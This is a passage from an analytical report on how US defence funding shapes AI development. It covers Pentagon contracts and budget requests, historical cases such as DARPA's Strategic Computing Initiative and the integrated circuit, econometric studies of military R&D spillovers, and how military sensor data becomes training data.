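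For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related programme for managing battles. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget, so Maven was in the long-term plan but its funding for the year was not settled. Programmes in the plan can also be cancelled. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled its contract for a new system to control GPS satellites after well over a decade of development.

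Maven is good evidence that military demand can last. The programme survived the loss of a major supplier, two changes of president and several reorganisations. But the decision to make Maven Smart System a program of record came nearly nine years after Project Maven began, and until then Palantir depended on renewals and new orders. This was easier for Palantir than for the company in the invented example because Palantir also sells the system's underlying data platform to civilian businesses, so Maven did not have to cover the whole cost of development. It also helped that NATO bought a version of the system, which gave Palantir a second military customer.

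### What the largest agreements guarantee

In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that merged 75 existing contracts into one. It lasts up to ten years and lets the Army and other Pentagon agencies buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products at a discount. The agreement makes it simpler for Palantir to sell to them and gives it good reason to expect orders, but the $10 billion is the maximum potential value and does not represent "any specific obligations or commitments" (U.S. Army, 2025).

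The cap averages $1 billion a year over ten years. Palantir already earned $903 million from defence in fiscal 2025, by Toh and Ayoub's count. Not all of that came from the Army, but the comparison suggests that much of the $10 billion would replace existing sales. The Army mainly benefits by avoiding resellers' fees and no longer negotiating dozens of separate contracts.

Anduril's agreement is much larger relative to its current sales. In March 2026 the Army awarded it a contract for software, hardware and services worth up to $20 billion, with a five-year base period, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion* (2026). That is about 22 times the $912 million that Anduril earned from defence in fiscal 2025. The $20 billion is again an upper limit, so valuing Anduril as if the Army had already agreed to spend it would be a serious mistake.

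The gap between the ceiling and the money committed may be even wider for the four agreements of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each capped at $200 million. A trade report put the money obligated under one of them at about $2 million, or 1 percent of the cap. The Intercept sued for the contract files and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* confirms the ceilings but gives no obligated sums, so it neither supports nor contradicts the $2 million figure. The total obligated has probably risen since, because later amendments added work to the agreements, though the government redacted the descriptions of that work.

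Besides cash, all four agreements allow the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on strategy and explain how well their models perform. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement places the company's engineers inside military units to help staff use its system. A company has a better chance of renewal if it knows what the armed forces will want next year and its engineers work beside the users. That advantage may be worth more to OpenAI than $2 million, or even $200 million, but it does not pay for training a frontier model.

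### The budget for 2027

The Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027, it requested $54.6 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Nearly all of that money depended on the reconciliation bill.

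Only a small part of this money was for AI. The Department of War divided the $53.6 billion that it wanted through reconciliation into five parts:

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed vehicles and expanding their production | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous systems under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and testing that let vehicles work together | 4.5 |
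| Training, personnel and exercises | 4.3 |

Software accounts for about 8 percent. Some of the other spending would also go to AI, since a drone the Pentagon buys may carry recognition software, but most of the money would go on vehicles, interceptors, containers and people. The Pentagon asked separately for $46 billion for computing centres, $2.4 billion for a classified effort called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $500 million for the pace-setting projects in Hegseth's January memorandum.

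Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, defended the use of reconciliation, telling reporters that it gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology, Breaking Defense reported. The 2025 reconciliation law supports his point about timing. It provided $156.2 billion for defence, and the Pentagon has until September 2029 to obligate it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Annual research funds, which pay for most of the Pentagon's software development, last two years and operating funds last one, so a company could get a longer order from a reconciliation fund.

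The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that one-time reconciliation money gives companies no reason to expect more. It also found that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed. Stopgap spending bills extend regular funding but not reconciliation money. The critics included Republicans such as Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told Air Force officials in April that he would put priority needs in the base budget or in a supplemental bill for war costs.

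One-time money could pay the $300 million development bill in the invented example, and the company would then need much less certainty about later income. But somebody would still have to pay for retraining and repairs in later years, so the system needs a place in the annual budget.

The House and Senate committees both offered the Group far less than it requested. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) includes $1 billion for the Group. The Senate committee's bill provides an additional $3 billion, spread across the services. The $1 billion would be more than four times what the Group received in 2026 but less than 2 percent of its request.

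The elections of November 2026 made the rest unlikely. Democrats won control of the House from January, and McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. The Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, against a request of about $1.45 trillion. Republicans could still have used their majority to pass a reconciliation bill before January, but Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said on 23 November that Congress was "out of time" (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

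On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first step towards combining another stopgap and the annual defence policy bill in one package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Senators were also discussing new money for munitions, tied to limits on offensive operations against Iran. The policy bill authorises programmes but does not pay for them, and the parties had not agreed on a full-year defence budget. Under a stopgap, the Group would normally continue to be funded at about last year's $225.9 million, unless Congress made an exception.

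Hegseth has meanwhile been planning a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September to bring together drone operations across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines and a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But Myers pointed out in October that the command's start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill (2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

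If the command opens, it could do more for suppliers than a single large payment. A permanent command has staff who train on particular equipment, notice when it fails and ask for replacements in every budget. Small companies that build autonomy software have had few customers like that. They may have to wait for one, since Hegseth can formally set up the command but needs Congress to fund its equipment.

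### Where defence is still the decisive buyer

In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion during the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is roughly $740 billion, or 55 times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the companies' figure covers all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and the Pentagon's includes a lot of drone hardware. Correcting for this would still leave them far apart. Even if Congress had approved all of the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation for autonomy and AI, that would have been about a seventh of what the four companies planned to invest.

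The Pentagon is therefore a minor customer for general-purpose language models. The four frontier agreements are worth at most $800 million in total. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest $740 billion a year, which is more than $800 million every ten hours. A military order can pay for adapting a model to a classified network or testing it on military tasks, but it has little influence on whether a company trains its next model.

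The comparison is much less relevant to specialised systems, because a data centre built for chatbots does not provide sonar recordings or time on a missile range. Defence is still the decisive buyer of software that identifies submarines by sound, recognises hostile radars, guides missiles or flies combat aircraft. These products have almost no civilian market and export controls limit foreign sales, so development mostly stops if the armed forces stop paying.

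Demand is steadier in the Air Force's programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.58 billion, all of it in the regular budget. Three congressional committees proposed between $2.44 billion and $2.58 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that writes flight software for these aircraft could lose the Air Force's business to a competitor, but Congress is unlikely to remove nearly all the programme's funding, as it may do to the Autonomous Warfare Group.

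Other products depend on defence for only some of their parts. Small drones use motors, cameras and chips that civilian demand has made cheap, while the armed forces pay for software that finds a target after the radio link fails. Maven Smart System puts military maps, targeting steps and weapons data on top of a commercial data platform and a commercial language model. The Pentagon decides whether that military layer exists, but has much less influence over how quickly the commercial platform and model improve.

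### Between prototype and production

The most familiar failure comes after a successful trial. Suppose a small company's prototype passes its tests in April 2027. The Pentagon has normally sent Congress its fiscal 2028 budget request by then, so the first regular request that can include production is for fiscal 2029. That money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest, 18 months after the trial. Over those 18 months, a team of 40 engineers at $250,000 each a year would cost the company $15 million. The wait is longer if Congress begins fiscal 2029 with a stopgap funding bill that bars new programmes.

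The office that paid for the prototype often has no budget for production, and the branch that would use the system may have planned to spend its money on something else. To address this gap, the House bill would provide $600 million for a fund that helps move new technology from small companies into production. That is small compared with the $16 billion the Pentagon obligated on prototype agreements in fiscal 2024. Some prototypes should not go into production, and a trial that reveals a bad product saves the Pentagon money. But the department does not track how many prototypes reach production, so nobody can tell how many good ones it loses.

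Annual budgets can also interrupt work that has already reached production. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under stopgap funding for the first time in their history. A large contractor can move its engineers to another programme until Congress agrees on a budget, but a start-up with one military product may have to dismiss them, and the next team will need months to learn the software.

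### Dependence on one supplier

A long relationship can leave the customer with no alternative. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, and until 2026 its Claude model supplied all the language-model functions in Maven Smart System. During contract talks in early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the military use of Claude. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. The Intercept reports that a federal judge later overturned the designation.

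The Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. According to CSIS, Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. The Pentagon soon reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified use of their models. Palantir says its software can work with different models, which should make the next change easier, but Maven still depends on Palantir to connect the models.

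Short contracts do not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a supplier charges $80 million a year and a competitor offers the same service for $60 million, but switching costs $50 million in new software and retraining. If the customer has funding for only two more years, switching would save $40 million but cost $50 million, so the first supplier keeps the work. With three years of funding, the customer would save $60 million and switch. A customer that cannot plan ahead may therefore stay with an expensive supplier year after year.

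The House bill requires a "modular open systems approach", which means building systems from parts with published interfaces so that other companies' parts can fit. This makes it easier to switch suppliers. It works better for a sensor or a language model than for the central software that connects them, because staff build their habits, data and procedures around that software. The Army gets lower prices from Palantir by merging 75 contracts into one, but may find it harder to leave later.

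### Requirements that age faster than the contract

Long contracts work best when the customer knows what it will need. A Patriot missile ordered in 2026 will probably still be useful in 2031. But drones and the defences against them now change "in a timeframe of weeks", Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces, said in April 2026, according to DefenseScoop. He defended using research money for the Autonomous Warfare Group, saying it would buy a series of improvements instead of one fixed design.

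The guaranteed contract in the invented example is also a risk for the Pentagon. If a much better system appears after two years, the department still owes $240 million for three more years of the old one. The Senate committee raised the same problem with multiyear contracts in general, saying that they tie up a growing share of the budget and leave less for unforeseen needs.

A long contract can also keep funding work whose requirements were never clear. Maven Smart System is meant to become central to the Pentagon's plan for linking all its sensors and weapons. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the department had no framework to guide that plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. Stable funding will keep Palantir's engineers at work, but without those goals the Pentagon will struggle to judge whether they are building the right thing.

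The Palantir and Anduril agreements handle ageing fairly well, because the Army can order the latest version each time and stop when something better appears. But this leaves the supplier unsure of renewal, as in the 70 percent case. The Pentagon could pay $121 million of the development cost upfront and then renew yearly. The company would have enough reason to invest and the Pentagon could still decline to renew, but taxpayers would lose the $121 million if the system failed.

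## What the historical and statistical evidence shows about military funding

Computers, microchips and driverless cars all received military money early on, and people who want more defence spending on AI often cite them. But armed forces tend to fund fields that already look promising, so progress that follows their investment may not be caused by it. Estimating the effect of military money requires judging what companies, universities and other governments would have done without it. The answer depends partly on whether the military paid for research, bought expensive early products, or organised competitions in which teams attempted the same task.

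### Research money: the Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the goal as a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

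DARPA planned the work in layers, so a delay in one layer could hold up everything above it. Better chips would make faster computers possible, those computers would run software for vision, speech and reasoning, and the software would go into a demonstration for each service. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system for planning battles. By 1985 DARPA was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions.

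The Army's vehicle eventually followed a paved road for 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 kilometres an hour, though changes in light and shadow often caused it to make errors. A sister project at Carnegie Mellon University put cameras and computers in a van called Navlab, and in 1989 a student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer it. The initiative also paid for early parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors, but it produced nothing that came close to thinking like a human.

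Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut the AI work severely. He thought the agency should "surf" on technologies that were already gathering force, and that AI was not the next wave. Much of the remaining money went to high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman judged that the initiative failed in its main aim but advanced many of its component technologies. The people designing chips, computers and AI software mostly pursued their own goals, so their work was never integrated.

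Schwartz was probably right that another few hundred million dollars would not have produced machine intelligence in 1990, because the neural networks that later succeeded needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. But his reasoning would also have ended the driving research, which took another fifteen years to succeed. Military customers are supposed to have the advantage of patience, but their patience with much of the AI programme lasted about four years.

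It is also unclear how much the initiative brought forward self-driving vehicles. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway at 96 kilometres an hour. A motorway is easier to drive than a winding test road, but Dickmanns made rapid progress without DARPA, and European carmakers and civilian research funds supported much of the later work.

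### Did DART repay thirty years of AI spending?

The initiative's most famous success is DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), a logistics planning program. Moving an army means matching thousands of loads to ships and aircraft, and one late ship can disrupt the whole schedule. DART let planners change a plan on screen and quickly see whether it was still feasible. Its developers proposed it in November 1990 and built a prototype in eight weeks. The military, which was then moving forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia, began using it around the start of the Gulf War in January 1991.

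Writers often repeat that DART paid back all the money DARPA had spent on AI over thirty years. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, attributes this claim to DARPA itself. A 2002 magazine article by Sara Reese Hedberg dates the break-even point to 1995, while other accounts place it during the Gulf War. Estimates of the wartime savings range from millions of dollars to billions. The accounts in circulation give no calculation that readers could check.

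There are good reasons to doubt that DART's savings repaid the military's spending on AI. American troops began flying to Saudi Arabia in August 1990, three months before anyone proposed DART, so it cannot have saved money on the first deployments. The spending was also large, since AI was a substantial part of the billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative alone. A proper estimate would count only what DART's plans saved compared with the plans staff would have made by hand.

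DART better supports the more modest claim that researchers could build a useful tool in eight weeks because they had already spent years on planning software and worked alongside officers with an urgent problem. The benefit went mainly to the military, so even an enormous saving would not show that defence money had advanced civilian AI.

### Early orders: SAGE and the integrated circuit

In the 1950s the US Air Force ordered SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports and directed fighters towards Soviet bombers. MIT designed it and IBM built the computers, each of which weighed about 250 tons. SAGE brought IBM roughly half a billion dollars, close to a tenth of its income in the late 1950s. It also gave the company experience in mass-producing magnetic-core memory, the standard computer memory of the next two decades. IBM then applied what it had learned about connecting distant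 terminals to a central computer when it built the Sabre reservation system with American Airlines.

SAGE was much less successful as a weapon. By the time the Air Force finished the network in 1963, the main Soviet threat was ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Core memory would probably have arrived anyway, since RCA was developing it too. The Air Force contributed a large order when few private customers needed computers that worked around the clock and responded within seconds.

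The best case for early purchases is the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild invented it separately in 1958 and 1959, neither under a military research contract. The Army was funding a different way to shrink electronics, small stacked modules made by RCA, and the Air Force was funding another, a Westinghouse project called molecular electronics. Integrated circuits soon overtook both.

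The government then became the first big customer. From 1962 engineers chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of the Minuteman II nuclear missile and for the computer that would navigate Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. An early Apollo computer contained about 4,100 of them. Weight and reliability mattered so much in these machines that their builders would pay prices no radio manufacturer could afford. John Tilton (1971), in *International Diffusion of Technology*, gives figures for American production, with defence and space purchases counted together:

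| Year | US output ($ million) | Average price ($) | Share bought for defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 8.33 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 2.33 | 37% |

Dividing the value of output by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Over those years, the price fell by about 23 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. Manufacturers learn from production, for example by finding out which steps ruin a batch, and government orders paid for nearly all of this early learning. From 1962 to 1964, defence and space programmes bought about $54 million of the $61 million total. Their purchases grew to about $115 million in 1968, but civilian demand grew faster.

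*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) cites the economist David Mowery's argument that the missile guidance contract was the "prize" that led Texas Instruments to develop the integrated circuit. Kilby invented the circuit about four years before the Minuteman order, so the prize explains the effort to make the circuits reliable and cheap better than it explains the invention. Companies also took risks of their own, as when Noyce cut some of Fairchild's prices below cost in the mid-1960s to attract civilian customers. Without Minuteman and Apollo, the circuits would probably still have become cheap, but several years later.

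### Shared tests

From 1971 to 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on computer programs to understand speech. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the agency's target of recognising connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. But the competing laboratories had used different tasks and grammars, so it was hard to tell whose methods were better, and DARPA ended the programme.

When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition research in the mid-1980s, a programme manager named Charles Wayne insisted that all teams take the same tests. DARPA paid for recordings and transcripts that every team could use for training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, held back other recordings for testing, sent them to all the teams at once and scored the results. The teams then met and explained their methods.

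The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it misses, I the number it adds, and N the number spoken. If someone speaks 100 words and the system gets five wrong, misses two and adds one, the error rate is 8 percent. A laboratory could no longer impress its sponsor with a rehearsed demonstration, and a good idea from one team spread to the others within a year.

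Statistical methods, which learn from recordings, did well in these tests and largely replaced rules written by experts. IBM had been developing such methods with its own money since the 1970s, so DARPA did more to spread them than to invent them. Laboratories without DARPA funding, including one at Cambridge University, entered the tests at their own expense. The recordings also remained useful. In 2011 Microsoft researchers trained a deep neural network on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that DARPA had sponsored two decades earlier, and cut the error rate on a standard test from 27.4 to 18.5 percent.

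DARPA and NIST extended the method to extracting facts from naval messages, searching documents and translating Arabic and Chinese. IBM researchers with some DARPA funding created BLEU, an automatic translation score that became the field's standard. NIST's translation tests were set up for intelligence needs, but Google came first in 2005. It had more data than any military contractor and used statistical models trained on huge amounts of text.

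The driverless-vehicle races were less controlled than the speech tests. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a 132-mile race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's car won. Carnegie Mellon's team won a 2007 race that added traffic and road rules.

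The prizes cost DARPA a few million dollars, but universities, carmakers and volunteers put in much more. Some of the rapid progress came from earlier grants, since Carnegie Mellon had been working on such vehicles for two decades. The races combined that knowledge with cheaper sensors and many new engineers. Google hired leading members of both winning teams for the self-driving car project it began in 2009. The Army gained less. In 2000 Congress had set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015, and the armed forces fell far short of it.

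### Does public money add to private research?

Case studies overrepresent successes because people write more about projects like the Minuteman chips than about failures like the stacked modules. Statistical studies include the failures, but researchers must separate the effect of funding from the reasons officials chose a particular firm or field.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, examined industries across rich OECD countries and individual firms in France. Simply comparing industries that received more defence research money with those that received less would mislead if governments favoured industries that were about to grow anyway. They therefore predicted each industry's funding from its usual share of the national total and changes in that total. A war can raise the total for reasons unrelated to any particular industry's prospects.

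"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 5 to 6 percent, an effect economists call crowding in. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research. This is an example of a spillover, an effect of military spending on civilian technology or private research. Productivity also rose modestly.

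The dollar effect of these percentages depends on how much the government and companies already spend. Suppose the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and the companies spend $500 million. Another $10 million of public money would lead the companies to spend about $25 million more. If the companies were spending only $50 million, they would add $2.5 million.

Gianluca Pallante, Emanuele Russo and Andrea Roventini found a smaller effect in a 2020 study of US states. According to a summary in *Fact of the Week*, published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, a 10 percent increase in military research funding raised private research spending by 1.1 to 1.4 percent. This estimate may be lower partly because a contractor's suppliers and imitators are often in other states. Both estimates are positive, so defence research is unlikely to simply replace private research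 on average, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Crowding in may happen partly because research contracts can lead to later sales. In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded American companies. They argue that firms invest alongside the government because the winner of a research contract often receives a production contract without competition. In the earlier version of their study, the average contractor received $93 million a year in production contracts and $18 million in research contracts.

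*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) reports that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. The company's scientists published 3 percent more papers and it employed 12 percent more renowned scientists, but it did not obtain more patents. To test whether the contracts caused these changes, Belenzon and Cioaca used changes in funding that had little to do with any one firm, including the shift in government spending when the Cold War ended.

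Belenzon and Cioaca could not observe the promise of later sales, which officials rarely write down, so they inferred it from patterns such as a stronger effect in large firms, which are more likely to have factories. Their data also cover every federal agency, and by 2015 nearly 40 percent of contract money came from outside the Pentagon. The effect has weakened over time, which they connect to reforms in the 1980s and 1990s that encouraged agencies to buy commercial products and hold separate competitions for production contracts. The current preference for commercial AI may therefore save money now but give companies less reason to do military research.

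### Whether to specify the product

The Air Force's small-business research programme offers the clearest comparison. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many proposals won.

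In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared firms just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it. These firms are nearly alike except that some won, so later differences between them are probably due to winning. The main sample included 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 16 percent. It also raised the chance of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although conventional awards paid about $150,000 and open awards about $50,000. Conventional winners were more likely to win further small-business awards. The Air Force regards that as a failure, because some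 firms live on research awards without selling a product.

Open competitions attracted younger firms, which might have done better anyway. But Howell and colleagues also found benefits among 507 firms that had tried the conventional route before applying to the open one, and among conventional competitions with broader topics. The freedom to propose an idea therefore seems to matter in itself. This fits the history of the integrated circuit, in which the military services specified the wrong ways to make electronics smaller.

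The size of the effects is uncertain. A later Pentagon contract does not prove that the original technology worked, and may be for a different one. None of the projects was classified. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force and another advised the Pentagon without pay, though the method leaves little room for favouritism. Anduril received its first government contract, an open award, in 2019, and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. The results suggest that the Pentagon can find firms like Anduril cheaply, but they do not show that it could build a frontier model this way.

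### The Second World War

The longest-run evidence concerns the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed much of America's research during the Second World War, including work on radar and mass-produced penicillin. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture before the war, but at the wartime peak it funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

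Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared patenting across clusters, their term for a field of technology in a particular county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Before World War II, patenting followed similar trends in clusters that later received wartime money and those that did not. By 1970, the clusters with the most wartime research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none.

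The increase did not come from the wartime contractors or depend on later government funding. New firms formed, other firms moved in, and inventors cited more work by their neighbours. Patenting in the most heavily funded technologies also grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. This makes it less likely that the money merely moved inventors between American counties, though war damage and postwar poverty may have held back Britain and France.

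Gross and Sampat themselves doubt how far this applies today, because research is now much larger, better organised and more international. They repeat this doubt in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. In 1940 public money went to universities that had almost none, and the work had a clear deadline and users waiting for it. An extra billion dollars for AI in California today would go to a region that already has many laboratories and investors.

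### Lost talent, secrecy and the reversal

A military project can hold back civilian technology by hiring people who would otherwise have worked on it. The supply of experienced researchers grows slowly, so some of any new government money goes to raising their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that studies that ignore this wage effect overstate the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50 percent.

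Part of the measured crowding in could therefore reflect higher pay, because a company that pays the same engineers more also reports higher research spending. Moretti and colleagues found that research employment increased as well, so higher pay cannot explain the whole effect. But an average across industries is weak evidence about a field where a few hundred people have rare skills. If a defence laboratory hires ten of the best machine learning researchers, civilian firms cannot replace them by spending more.

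Secrecy reduces spillovers more directly. By the mid-1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, so it produced almost no spillover. The internet's builders relied instead on American researchers who had discovered the same ideas independently and published them.

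*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) examines about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The affected firms shifted their patenting to other fields for at least fifteen years, and secrecy also slowed commercial use and later inventions. It did keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. The most productive military programmes therefore kept much of their work unclassified. Texas Instruments could sell a civilian version of a missile chip because the basic manufacturing method was not secret.

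Since about 2012, AI technology has flowed mostly from civilian research to the military, reversing the earlier pattern. That year a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using processors designed for video games and photographs from the public internet. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Project Maven. LSE's *Bottom up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021) quotes a 2019 memo in which the Pentagon conceded that companies outside a "technologically isolated" defence industry were developing most of the decisive information technology.

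Howell and colleagues found that the largest traditional contractors' patents had long been growing less innovative relative to those of other American firms, even as the contractors' profits grew. Mergers had left the Pentagon with fewer of these companies to choose from. Commercial AI developers still benefit from methods and datasets that the military funded decades ago, but this does not mean that a new defence programme would have a similar effect.

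### What carries over to frontier models

The data in the four main statistical studies all predate the spread of frontier models. Howell and colleagues followed their firms until January 2023, and the other data end earlier. Applying the results to today's AI companies can produce absurd numbers. For example, if a company spends $10 billion a year on research and has $20 million in government research funding, the percentages from Moretti and colleagues imply that an extra $2 million from the government would lead it to spend at least $500 million more of its own money. It would be unreasonable to expect that, because the estimate comes from industries where public money was a much larger share of total research funding.

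Belenzon and Cioaca give a more believable estimate, finding that companies added $5.3 million of their own money for every $10 million in contracts. At that rate, even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million allowed under its four frontier agreements on research, the companies would add only about $420 million, which is small compared with their existing budgets. The true effect is probably even smaller, because guaranteed sales encourage research most when a product has no other market, and language models have an enormous one.

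The precedent of early military purchasing applies least well to general-purpose models. The government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, so it could support manufacturers while their product was too expensive for anyone else. Language models had a mass market before most soldiers could use one at work. But the armed forces are still the main buyer of some products, such as submarine-hunting drones and radiation-resistant chips. A large early order for these may lower prices, as Minuteman orders did for integrated circuits, provided the manufacturer can make many units of much the same design.

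Shared tests carry over better because the funder needs neither a large budget nor a dominant share of the market. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, DARPA offered prizes for systems that automatically find and repair software faults. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams access to their models, so DARPA improved what people could do with frontier models without paying to train one. The finalists released their systems for others to use.

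Such a contest is harder to run on secret material. Cambridge University could enter the speech tests because the recordings were available, and the winners explained their methods, so everyone could learn from them. The Pentagon can still use a classified test to find out which of five suppliers is best. But a university laboratory with a better idea cannot enter, and the losing suppliers may never find out why they lost.

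## What military sensor data offers, and how it becomes training data

DARPA's speech tests relied on recordings it had paid people to make. Armed forces also collect data in their ordinary work, including drone video, radar images, underwater sound and the radio signals of foreign equipment. In its January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War listed "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among America's main advantages in AI. Developers can do little with such data until someone finds the relevant parts and labels what they contain, which can take far longer than training the model.

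### What armed forces record

A carmaker can film a million pedestrians by driving around a city, but nobody can film enemy air-defence launchers that way, because there may be only a few hundred of them and their crews hide them in woods. A navy may have just a few hours of sound from a new class of submarine, recorded by following one, and the same submarine sounds different in warmer or shallower water.

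Some military recordings also look very different from civilian data. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. A tank appears in such an image as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle, so a model trained on photographs cannot recognise it. Radio receivers pick up the pulses of hostile radars, but armies save some radar settings for wartime, so nobody can record those until fighting starts.

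Combat footage shows how an enemy behaves when it expects an attack. Vehicles swerve, park under nets or sit beside inflatable decoys. Footage from a training range has much less of this, because the drivers of the target vehicles are not in danger.

Combat also produces outcomes that can be used to label data. After a strike, a second drone may film burning ammunition or a heap of painted plywood, so the target can be labelled "tank" or "decoy" based on what happened rather than on an analyst's opinion. DELTA, the software that Ukraine's forces use to track the battle, records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry. But outcomes exist only for targets that somebody decided to strike. They are therefore much more useful for correcting false alarms than misses, because if an analyst dismisses a real tank as a decoy, usually nobody attacks it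 and nobody learns of the mistake.

### From the camera to the fielded model

Suppose an army wants a model that finds one rare type of armoured vehicle in drone video. It first has to record the video along with its time, place, altitude and camera type, which developers will need to separate snowy footage from sandy footage. Image quality also matters. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Reuters that models learn to recognise targets by shape and colour (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). Compressing video to send it over a weak radio link may remove the details that distinguish one vehicle from another.

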